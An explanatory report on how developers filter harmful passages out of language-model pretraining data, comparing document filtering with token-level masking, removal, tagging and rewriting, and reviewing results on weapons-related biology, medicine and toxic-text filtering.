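# Harmful passages in mostly harmless documents: filtering training data by document or by token

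## What a mixed document is and what a filter can do to it

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, a developer trains the model to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The model's later abilities depend heavily on what that text contains, so developers try to keep out material such as instructions for making weapons, racist tracts and people's private details. These collections are too large for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained each of their research models, which were small by commercial standards, on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Programs therefore do the filtering, usually by document, which means they score each web page as a whole and either keep or remove all of it.

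Many training documents do not suit that scheme because only part of their text is harmful. These are called mixed documents. Some contain a harmful passage in otherwise harmless text, and others quote harmful material in order to analyze or criticize it. The rest of this report uses two invented examples.

Page A is a hobbyist's 2,000-token web article on an innocent subject. A 60-token passage somewhere in the middle gives dangerous technical information. The other 1,940 tokens are harmless.

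Essay B is a 1,000-token essay in which a historian quotes 150 tokens of a hateful pamphlet and critiques it in the other 850. Philosophers distinguish using a sentence from mentioning it, and the historian only mentions the hateful sentences that the pamphleteer used.

### How a model learns from a token

A language model takes in text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the text itself contains the correct next token. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training algorithm then shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text.

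If each token also gets a weight w, the loss for one document is

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, the bar means "given", and the sum runs over every token in the document. Ordinary pretraining sets every weight to 1. A token with weight 0 adds nothing of its own to the loss, so the model gets no training signal to predict it.

The model can still learn from such a token, because each token enters the formula in two places. It appears to the left of the bar when the model has to predict it, and to the right of the bar in the term for every later token. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls these the token's target role and its context role. The weight affects only the target role, so a developer who wants to change the context role has to change the text.

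### The options, written as weights

If the filter keeps a document whole, every wᵢ stays at 1. The model learns to predict all 2,000 tokens of Page A, including the 60 harmful ones, and all 1,000 tokens of Essay B.

Document filtering gives the document one score and sets every wᵢ to 0 once the score passes a threshold. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe a rule that scores each sentence, averages the scores, and gives the document zero loss if the average falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Averaging can cause dilution, in which the surrounding harmless text weakens a short harmful passage's effect on the score. O'Brien and colleagues instead send any document with two or more blocklisted words to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely the text is to belong to the unwanted subject, and remove the document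 if the estimate is high enough. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores each page of a web-scale corpus for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and a low score on any one of them is enough to remove the page.

In practice, the developer deletes the document instead of computing its loss and multiplying it by zero, and uses the computing time to train on other text. Korbak and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both went over the surviving documents more than once, so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Dropping Page A therefore does not shorten training, but it removes the page's 1,940 harmless tokens along with its 60 harmful ones, about 32 harmless tokens for each harmful one. Dropping Essay B removes 850 harmless tokens along with 150 harmful ones.

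Loss masking sets wᵢ to 0 for the harmful tokens only and leaves them in the input. On Page A, the model learns to predict 1,940 tokens and receives the other 60 only as input. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that training changes the model's internal representation of a masked token only in ways that help it predict later unmasked tokens.

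Token removal masks the loss and also replaces each harmful token in the input with a placeholder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares the trade-offs of masking alone and removal. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still build a useful representation of the harmful material because that material stays in its context. Removal prevents this but leaves a gap in the text. The gap is small in Page A, but in Essay B the historian's rebuttals now respond to 150 placeholders, and the model loses whatever it might have learned from seeing an ugly claim beside its refutation. If the harmful passage came at the end of Page A, masking and removal would train the model identically on that page, because no later token would have the passage as context.

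A cruder method, related to removal, cuts out the passage and joins the text on either side. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) does this to lines of boilerplate on web pages, then rejects any document that has lost more than 5% of its tokens. A developer who applied the same rule to harmful passages would keep Page A, which would lose 3% of its tokens, and reject Essay B, which would lose 15%. Developers also combine operations within one corpus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual and similar content and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of the model's pretraining data.

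Weights can also be negative. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rank documents by medical content and drop the highest-ranked ones, which together make up 20% of the corpus's tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that raises the loss on some of the dropped documents, which is in effect a weight of −1. Wang and colleagues try an unlikelihood penalty, which no fixed weight reproduces exactly. It replaces log p with log(1 − p) for the harmful tokens, so that training lowers the probability the model gives them.

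Tagging and rewriting change the text and leave its weights at 1. Korbak and colleagues put a control token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of every sentence, and start the finished model's output with the "good" one. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scatters a warning token through unsafe text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the warning has a 5% chance of appearing at each position of a flagged example. A flagged Page A would carry about 100 warnings, nearly all of them in harmless text. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) places markers more sparingly, with one before each sentence whose hazard score passes a threshold.

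These schemes also differ in the weight they give the tag. Lee and colleagues give it 0, so that the model never learns to write it. Sam and colleagues let the model predict the tag like any other word, because they want to use that prediction when the finished model is writing. A high probability that the tag comes next is then a sign to abandon that continuation.

Rewriting changes a document the most because it replaces the original wording, though the facts may survive. Maini and colleagues had a language model rephrase unsafe pages so that each page explains its own risks and every sentence is safe to read on its own. In one of their examples, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

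| Option | Weight on the harmful tokens | What the model reads in their place | Page A: harmless / harmful tokens it learns to predict | Essay B: harmless / harmful tokens it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | the original tokens | 1,940 / 60 | 850 / 150 |
| Document filtering | 0, as for the whole document | nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Loss masking | 0 | the original tokens | 1,940 / 0 | 850 / 0 |
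| Token removal | 0 | placeholders | 1,940 / 0 | 850 / 0 |
| Tagging | 1 | the original tokens and a marker | 1,940 / 60 | 850 / 150 |
| Rewriting | 1, on the new text | new wording | depends on the rewrite | depends on the rewrite |

The table shows the case where the document filter catches both documents and the other methods find exactly the right tokens. If the document filter misses Page A, the result is the same as keeping it.

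### Threshold, precision and recall

A filter's precision is the share of the text it flags that is harmful, and its recall is the share of the harmful text that it flags. Page A and Essay B together have 3,000 tokens, 210 of them harmful. Dropping both documents gives a precision of 7% and a recall of 100%. Dropping only Essay B raises precision to 15% and lowers recall to 71%. A token-level filter that flags 200 tokens, 160 of them harmful, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 76%.

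The threshold is the score at which the filter acts, and moving it trades precision against recall. A lower bar for removal catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford by default pick the threshold that maximizes F1, a kind of average of precision and recall. Others deliberately favor recall. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than let dangerous text through, and Maini and colleagues run two safety scorers and use the worse verdict. *CuraWeb* uses "precision" in a different sense, calling its any-low-mark rule precision-oriented because it keeps the remaining text purer, though the same rule favors recall when measured on the text it removes.

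Both numbers also depend on someone's decision about which tokens are harmful. In Essay B, a filter that masks the 150 quoted tokens is perfect if those tokens count as harmful, but has a precision of zero if only a writer's own use of hateful language counts. Some labeling schemes try to account for this. The one in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) has a middle label, Topical, between Safe and Toxic, though most of the pages that its classifier wrongly flagged were of the kind the paper calls "reporting". Rathi and Radford caution that their classifier looks for tokens related to a body of knowledge, while a developer wants to remove the tokens that make the model more capable, and these may not be the same tokens.

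### Knowledge, style and disposition

Developers filter for at least three different reasons, and much confusion comes from treating results about one as results about another.

Knowledge is the clearest case. The developer picks a forget domain (the subject the model should not learn) and a retain domain (the subjects it should learn). O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew no weapons-related biology but were competent at everything else. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the forget domain and tested whether the models still learned related biology. Page A poses this kind of problem.

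Toxic style concerns how a model writes. Korbak and colleagues define toxicity roughly as rude or disrespectful comments that drive people out of a conversation, and they measure how much of it their models produce. Essay B raises this problem, which is complicated by the fact that recognizing toxic text and producing it are different abilities. Wang and colleagues built their method around that difference, since a model that moderates comments needs to recognize abuse.

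Dispositions are tendencies to act in certain ways, such as refusing a dangerous request, complying with it, deceiving, or being candid. A model can have knowledge without the disposition to share it. Lee and colleagues aim for this when they train a model on hazardous answers and have it refuse by default. Conversely, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues lacked dangerous knowledge but could still use it when a prompt supplied it.

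Giving tokens zero weight has different effects depending on the content being filtered. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained without medical text has not trained on medical tokens, whereas a model trained without toxic text has still seen nearly all the same words in harmless contexts. For dispositions, such as a tendency to lie, it is even harder to say which tokens carry the harm. A story about a machine that lies to its makers may contain no sentence that anyone would flag. Rathi and Radford hypothesize that their findings on medicine extend to such traits.

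### The disagreement

One view is that a developer should drop a mixed document whole, because the web is large, the classifier is simple, and losing the historian's 850 tokens seems acceptable if it ensures that the pamphlet is removed. Rathi and Radford instead defend masking or removing only the harmful tokens, because the harm is in those tokens and the rest of the page is worth having. Others would keep the passage and mark it as harmful. Lee and colleagues, for instance, argue that a model refuses more accurately when it has learned about the material it is refusing.

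The choice between these views depends largely on three questions. Can a classifier find a short passage, such as the 60 tokens in Page A, and how much harmless text does it flag along with it? Does the criticism around a quotation change what a model learns from it, so that the model learns something different from Essay B than from the bare pamphlet? And when does acting on tokens change a model's behavior more than dropping documents does? The last answer may well differ between knowledge, style and disposition.

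## The case for dropping the whole document

A developer who drops mixed documents whole makes only one decision about each. O'Brien and colleagues' web corpus held about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 tokens per document, so a token filter would make about 1,200 times as many decisions as a document filter. A classifier reads all the text in either case, so the saving is mostly in human work. Someone who doubts a document filter can read fifty of the pages it flagged and answer yes or no for each. To check a token filter, the same person has to decide where in a paragraph the harm begins and ends, and whether an ordinary word inside a dangerous sentence counts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe the easier kind of check in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They read samples of what their filter had flagged and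 found the weapons information they were looking for.

Experts also tend to label whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 research papers on sensitive biology that specialists had already collected, and the specialists' labels applied to whole papers.

Document filtering also leaves no damaged text behind. Page A either stays as the hobbyist wrote it or is removed, so the model never has to predict the sentence after a gap. It is uncertain how much such gaps matter. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens built at the Allen Institute for AI, includes two relevant experiments. Soldaini and colleagues got better models from separate Reddit posts than from posts stitched together into threads, and they suspect that the threads' artificial formatting did the damage. Replacing personal details with placeholders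 had no effect on their models, but this changed only 0.02% of web documents, too few to show much.

The most interesting argument for dropping the whole document is that a capable model might work out part of a removed passage from the text around it. The hobbyist may introduce the 60-token passage on Page A, refer back to it two paragraphs later, and answer a reader's question about it at the bottom of the page. Dropping the page removes these clues, which a filter that removes only the 60 tokens would leave in place.

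A result from O'Brien and colleagues, who were testing something else, lends some support to the argument that a model can infer removed facts from the text around them. They asked a language model to rewrite the sensitive papers so that the science was wrong, and in one version to fill them with high-school cell biology. They mixed these false papers into the training of models that had never seen the real ones. This often raised the models' scores on a test of dangerous biology, even though false papers should not teach right answers. The researchers suspect that text with a biological flavor made the models better at guessing on a multiple-choice test, which is a weaker ability than inferring the missing facts. The direct comparison so far also goes against the inference argument. In the largest medical models of Rathi and Radford, token removal caused a compute slowdown of over 7,000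 times, against around 30 times for document filtering.

A defender of document filtering can also argue that mixed documents may not matter much. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific knowledge from only a small subset of their training documents. If most of those are papers devoted to the subject, a developer who removes them has removed the main source of that knowledge, and the occasional mixed document adds little.

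### Results on weapons-related knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the specialists' papers. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of them, then checked that each term, on its own, pointed to biological risk. The finished blocklist had 6,178 terms. Any two of them trigger the filter however long the document is, so this stage avoids dilution. If the passage in Page A contains two listed terms, the page triggers the filter whatever its other 1,940 tokens contain. The classifier that follows the blocklist is also partly protected from dilution, because it reads a very long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk passes the threshold.

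The blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive documents in two test sets. Its precision was 58% on the first set, which was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% on the second, which also included web pages. Building and running the full pipeline added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a final 50 billion tokens richer in science and question-answering. Their strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. Their weak filter removed the same web documents, but in the final phase it kept some flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so it removed only 4.96%.

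The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a second version in which the model does not see the options side by side, and they checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

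| Model | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge, 57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they still beat guessing by nine or ten points, so the filters removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The researchers also set aside MMLU's high-school and college biology questions as knowledge worth keeping. They report only minor effects on general capabilities, the group of tests that includes these questions, but their firmer claim of no net degradation covers subjects outside biology. In the final phase of the weak filter, they replaced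 the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This probably helped, because the model still trained on about as much science as before.

Filtering holds up better than other safeguards when someone tampers with the finished model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on text of their choice. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology, and the models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal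 processing of harmful material.

The researchers note that 10,000 training steps is not many, since an attacker who can manage a hundred can manage thousands. They think finding good training text would be harder. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless stand-in.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions about biological threats, each answerable from the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense the researchers tried, alone or in combination, held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness in filtering could matter a good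 deal for a model that can search the web, though the researchers note that a person could run the same search without the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might benefit from the model's ability to use supplied text, because it could connect the model to a database of sensitive material for vetted users only.

Chen and colleagues tried document filtering on a wider subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both had the same number of examples. They compared six ways of scoring a document, from matching the names of dangerous substances to having a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apply a written definition of harmful content. The large model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole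 corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier reached 0.94.

Their next result is a reason to be cautious about such scores. When they combined the large model's judgment with the small classifier's in a two-step filter, the trained model's score on dangerous knowledge went up slightly. They had tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and they suspect that real web pages are different enough to change how the classifiers rank.

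The filter they settled on, the small classifier alone, lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over chance, which is the 33% reduction they report. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose or ordinary natural science. But the absolute effect is small, at 2.9 percentage points, and they left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

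Neither study separates mixed documents from documents that are harmful throughout. The great majority of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed in their final training phase were web pages or academic papers from the Semantic Scholar collection, and the papers were mostly biomedical. The two studies are therefore good evidence that filtering by document can suppress technical knowledge, at least when much of it comes from documents devoted to the subject. They are weaker evidence about pages like Page A and hardly any evidence about Essay B. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their result extends to toxic language or to a model's willingness to help with harmful requests.

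### What developers do

Dolma is one of the few large corpora whose makers have published their filtering rules in detail, and the rules vary with the material. To filter toxic text from web pages, Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers on a public set of labeled comments, one for hateful text and one for sexual text. They deleted any sentence that scored above a threshold and kept the rest of the page. For personal information (email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses), they replaced each item with a placeholder if a page contained five or fewer, and dropped the page if it contained more. They dropped only 0.001% of documents for this reason.

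Elsewhere they filtered more coarsely. They dropped a Reddit post entirely if it contained any personal information, reasoning that many posts are too short to be worth repairing. They also dropped any code file in which a scanning tool found secrets such as passwords, and they excluded every post from 26,123 Reddit communities that were banned or marked as unsuitable for work. In general, they repaired long documents that contained a little bad material and discarded short or heavily affected ones. By that logic, Page A and Essay B would both be candidates for repair.

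Commercial developers disclose much less. In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues listed statements by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. The companies did not specify in these statements what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged the result. Rathi and Radford, writing in early 2026, describe the filtering at most leading laboratories as basic. The Beam report describes both filtering and scrubbing, which at least suggests a mixed practice like Dolma's. A company's statement that it "filters" its data therefore leaves open whether it would delete all of Page A, delete a passage from it, or miss the passage.

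### What the cut takes with it

The main objection to document filtering is over-removal. Some of the best examples come from O'Brien and colleagues, who printed random samples of what their weak filter removed from the final phase. These include a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament that ended after a day because of the COVID-19 pandemic, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about how to protect C# code from copying. The classifier reviewed all three and rejected them because the researchers had set its threshold at about 0.01, so in effect a document had to look almost certainly harmless to stay. The researchers concede that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They did not measure those rates on the actual training data because labeling enough of it would have been too much work.

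The threshold makes a large difference. The researchers also trained a model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 in both phases. This filter removed 0.94% of the web documents, while the blocklist alone removed 8.42%, a difference of about 30 million documents in a corpus of 410 million.

Losing a basketball page does little harm, but older work on toxicity filters found systematic errors, which are harder to dismiss. The standard example is C4, a web corpus of about 175 billion tokens whose makers dropped any page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual vocabulary. Dodge and colleagues studied the corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), their study showed that such blocklists suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with innocent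 mentions of body parts and identities. Rathi and Radford conclude from the same study that unwanted tokens often appear in otherwise harmless documents. These are like the mixed documents discussed here, except that many contain nothing harmful at all.

Xu and colleagues also showed, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), that filtering on words that mark an identity can make a model worse for people with that identity. O'Brien and colleagues cite Welbl and colleagues' *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) on both cultural bias in moderation and the harm filtering can do to dataset quality.

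To see whether the problem persists, Stranisci and colleagues took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extracted sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. They ran these sentences through four pretraining filters: the C4 word list, a list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs after release, on the same sentences.

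At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. Among these, the C4 word list flagged 77% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women, 47% for men and 99% for Central Americans. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8% of the sentences that mention Central Americans and HateBERT fewer than 1%, while the list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. These percentages cover only text that some filter had already caught, so they do not measure how much writing about each group a filter would remove from a corpus. They do show that flagging rates depend heavily on the filter, and that the crude word list most often flags mentions of the groups that Dodge and colleagues were worried about.

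Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove the document each came from. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Their reasons for keeping text included practical information (76 sentences), political opinions (54), the representation of a group (37) and first-person testimony (16). One sentence flagged by Dolma's classifier describes how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin, and a student wanted to keep it for people with warts. Their reasons for removal included the sexualized selling of sex workers (41), encouragement to take risks such as buying drugs (35), racial objectification (32) and hate speech (14).

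The 88.5% figure comes from a sample that is harder than ordinary flagged text, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. It is therefore not an error rate for filters in general. It also rests on only two annotators, who disagreed with each other about 15% of the time. Still, even a much lower figure would be a problem for a developer who drops whole documents, because each mistake about a sentence can remove a whole page. The students judged single sentences, whereas the C4 rule discards the entire page for one listed word.

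Removing too much text also does not reliably improve recall. Among 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, one guardrail classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, a category that three of the filters are meant to catch. The guardrail may be wrong about many of them, given how often the students overruled it and the other two guardrails.

### Replacing the lost text

Dropping Page A also discards 1,940 harmless tokens, but the web is so large that a developer can easily replace them. The loss matters only if the finished model is worse. Both main studies give this argument limited support, since they kept the amount of training constant and neither found a clear loss outside the subjects near the target.

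Even Soldaini and colleagues, who ran short of text when they built the Dolma dataset, could have found more. They tried two thresholds for deleting toxic sentences. The stricter one removed 29% to 35% of the text and the looser one 5.5% to 7.3%. Models trained on the stricter version generally did better on tests, but the team chose the looser one because they wanted at least two trillion tokens. Their filters for quality, toxicity and duplication overlapped very little, so together they removed more text than the team had expected. However, the team had used only 25 of the 97 available snapshots of Common Crawl, and they planned to start later versions with more web text and filter it more strictly.

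The reply works less well for scarce kinds of text. Rathi and Radford note that losing harmless text matters most when data are limited, and data are already limited for some kinds of text. The academic collection from which O'Brien and colleagues removed so many biomedical papers holds about 40 million papers, and their final training phase already used 31 million documents from it. A developer who wants a model to be good at ordinary biology cannot replace a discarded virology review with text on an unrelated subject. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter does most of its damage in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. Replacing the removed papers with approved science, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is sensible as long as there is enough of it.

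More text also does not help when the filter's mistakes are systematic. Suppose a word list removes most pages on which transgender people describe their own lives. If the developer fetches a billion more pages, the same list will remove most pages of this kind from the new text too. The corpus returns to its old size with the same gap, which will not show up on a general benchmark like MMLU.

This problem is severe for Essay B. A thousand tokens of other history writing can replace the historian's prose, but few documents rebut that particular pamphlet, and a good rebuttal usually quotes what it rebuts. A document filter that catches the pamphlet's sentences will tend to catch the rebuttals too, however many the web contains. Page A is a much easier case for the same filter, provided that the hobby is common and other people have written about it without the dangerous passage.

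## The case for masking or removing only the harmful tokens

A filter that masks or removes only the harmful tokens would keep the historian's rebuttal. The general argument for such a filter is that it reaches the same recall as a document filter with higher precision. Suppose a corpus consists of ten pages like Page A and one 2,000-token manual that is entirely harmful. It has 22,000 tokens, 2,600 of them harmful. A document filter that drops only the manual has perfect precision and a recall of 77%. To reach 90% recall, it must also drop six of the ten pages, and then only 17% of the 14,000 tokens it discards are harmful. A token filter can reach 90% recall by flagging 2,925 tokens, even if one in five of those is harmless. The document classifier in this example makes no mistakes, so a better one would not help. The document filter's precision falls because it can only drop whole pages.

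How much this matters in practice depends on how common mixed documents are. Rathi and Radford estimated this for medicine, their stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their token classifier labeled no tokens as medical in about 23% of the documents in their corpus, and more than a tenth of the tokens as medical in 37%. The remaining 40% or so had some medical text, but no more than a tenth. The classifier is imperfect, so some of these documents probably contain only text wrongly labeled as medical, but many must resemble Page A. For example, one page in their sample praises hydroponic farming and briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella.

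Their document classifier judged 18% of documents to be medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical by the researchers' own labels. Filtering by document therefore discarded roughly one harmless token for every medical one, even though the document classifier had a higher F1 score on its task (0.94) than the token classifier had on its own (0.89).

### The medical experiment

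Rathi and Radford trained four series of models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One series trained on all the text, and the other three each used a different method: document filtering, loss masking or token removal.

The forget domain was medicine, which the researchers defined to include symptoms, treatments, medical devices, human physiology and virology. They excluded public health, psychiatry, pregnancy, and genetics and biochemistry without a medical use. Because this boundary divides biology, an imprecise filter would damage biology before any other retain domain.

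They compared token and document filtering by setting each classifier's threshold at a series of values that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered corpus and measured its loss on medical text and on biology text. A high medical loss means that the filter worked, and a high biology loss means that it did collateral damage. For any given medical loss, the models with token filtering had the lower biology loss, so token filtering did less damage for the same intended effect.

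Medicine and biology often appear in the same document. An article on how cells copy their DNA may include a paragraph on cancer, and a document filter must keep or remove the whole article. As the developer lowers the threshold to catch more medicine, the filter starts removing documents that contain less of it, so more biology is lost for each additional medical token removed. A token filter can remove only the paragraph on cancer. It still makes mistakes near the boundary between medicine and biology, and in later tests, models trained with token filtering did slightly worse on biology questions than unfiltered models.

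### Compute slowdown

It is hard to say what a given rise in medical loss means, so Rathi and Radford convert it into training compute. They first plot the medical loss of the unfiltered models against the compute used to train them, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line, which means that the loss follows a power law:

L ∝ C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and α is a constant that sets the slope. Every doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. The researchers then take a filtered model that used compute C_f and look up its medical loss on this line. The line gives the compute C_b that an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss, and the compute slowdown is C_f / C_b.

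For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. Developers commonly increase training text in proportion to model size, in which case compute grows with the square of the size. On that assumption, the largest model with token removal predicts medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million parameters, and the one with document filtering roughly as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million.

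The slowdown factors of 7,000 and 30 differ much more than the underlying losses, because α is usually small. If α were 0.1 (an invented value), a medical loss 1.4 times as high would correspond to a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 2.4 times as high to a slowdown of more than 6,000. A modest error in measuring the loss would also change the larger figure a great deal. The ranking of the two methods is more certain than the exact numbers, since token filtering beat document filtering at every size the researchers tried.

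Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. A filtered model still improves at medical text with more compute, but more slowly than an unfiltered one, so the gap widens. Glarou and Jaggi, who also filtered out medicine, saw a related pattern when they compared token filtering with their method of raising the loss on medical documents. Token filtering caught up with their method earlier at 1.03 billion parameters than at 521 million. They suggest that medical passages in the documents a document filter keeps may matter more as models grow.

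It is uncertain whether the trend continues in larger models. The largest model in these experiments is far smaller than commercial models, and Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend reverses. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a search tool returns while the model is answering.

Filtering became about ten times less effective when the researchers trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of training and only then began masking. A developer who wants the full benefit therefore needs a working token classifier before training starts.

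### Does a high loss mean that the model knows less?

Text loss favors the token methods, especially loss masking, because it measures how well a model predicts medical tokens, which masking does not train it to do. A model never trained to predict the word "catheter" will give it a low probability, whatever it has learned about catheters from seeing the word as context. A model trained with document filtering has at least learned the vocabulary, because it was trained to predict "catheter" on the pages the filter missed. Some of the gap between 7,000 and 30 may therefore reflect vocabulary rather than medical knowledge.

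Rathi and Radford's own results give another reason for caution, because a model can have a high loss on medical text and still recover the knowledge easily. They also tried an unlearning method, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of medical text. The resulting models started with a much higher medical loss than the filtered ones but recovered faster when fine-tuned on medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the loss of an unfiltered model.

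Two of Rathi and Radford's other tests depend less on predicting medical text word for word. The first used multiple-choice questions. The researchers taught the models the format with about 122,000 questions, then tested them on two collections of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and on the medical subjects in MMLU. The filtered models scored close to chance on the two exam collections. The models with token filtering did worse than the model with document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical part of MMLU. They did about as well as that model on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep. The results were much the same when the researchers instead took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice.

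Token filtering does have an advantage here, but it looks much smaller than on text loss. One reason is that once document filtering has brought a model's score close to chance, a better filter can't lower it much further.

In the second test, the models wrote free answers to health questions, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged them. Rathi and Radford report the results inconsistently. In the body of the paper, they write that the models with token filtering were 4 times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model and 10 times less correct. In a figure caption, they write that correctness fell by up to 20 times, and relevance and coherence by 3 times. The two correctness figures might be compatible if 20 is the worst case among several models, but that would not explain why the caption gives a smaller figure for coherence and relevance. The safest reading is that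 token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer and reduced coherence and relevance by a factor of three or four. Document filtering reduced all three by less.

The models' answers to a question about how adults usually get botulism illustrate the difference. The unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The model with document filtering linked the illness to food but named salmonella and several other wrong causes. The model with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model with token removal described botulism as the formation of a new cell in the body. Document filtering left some relevant knowledge, while the token methods left almost none. None of the three filtered models responded that it did not know, which would be a serious fault in a product. Rathi and Radford did, however, train models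 with token filtering to refuse medical questions.

On ordinary requests with no medical content, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. The researchers saw a very slight decline but note that it comes from a single training run.

### From medicine to weapons

Medical text is easy to recognize because much of its vocabulary is specific to medicine. Lee and colleagues point out that in dual-use fields, the hazardous knowledge and the harmless expertise around it share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. The 60 tokens in Page A could all be ordinary technical words that are dangerous only in combination. Rathi and Radford's classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, so it can distinguish a virus in a person from a virus in a computer. It is harder to distinguish a dangerous procedure from a safe one that uses the same words, and the medical experiment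 did not require this. Rathi and Radford concede that dual-use information is difficult to filter with classifiers.

One small experiment goes beyond medicine. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, includes a case study on biology related to weapons. The researchers took O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly text from the forget domain of the WMDP benchmark. They then estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's score on the benchmark's harder questions. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from leaving out a random 10%.

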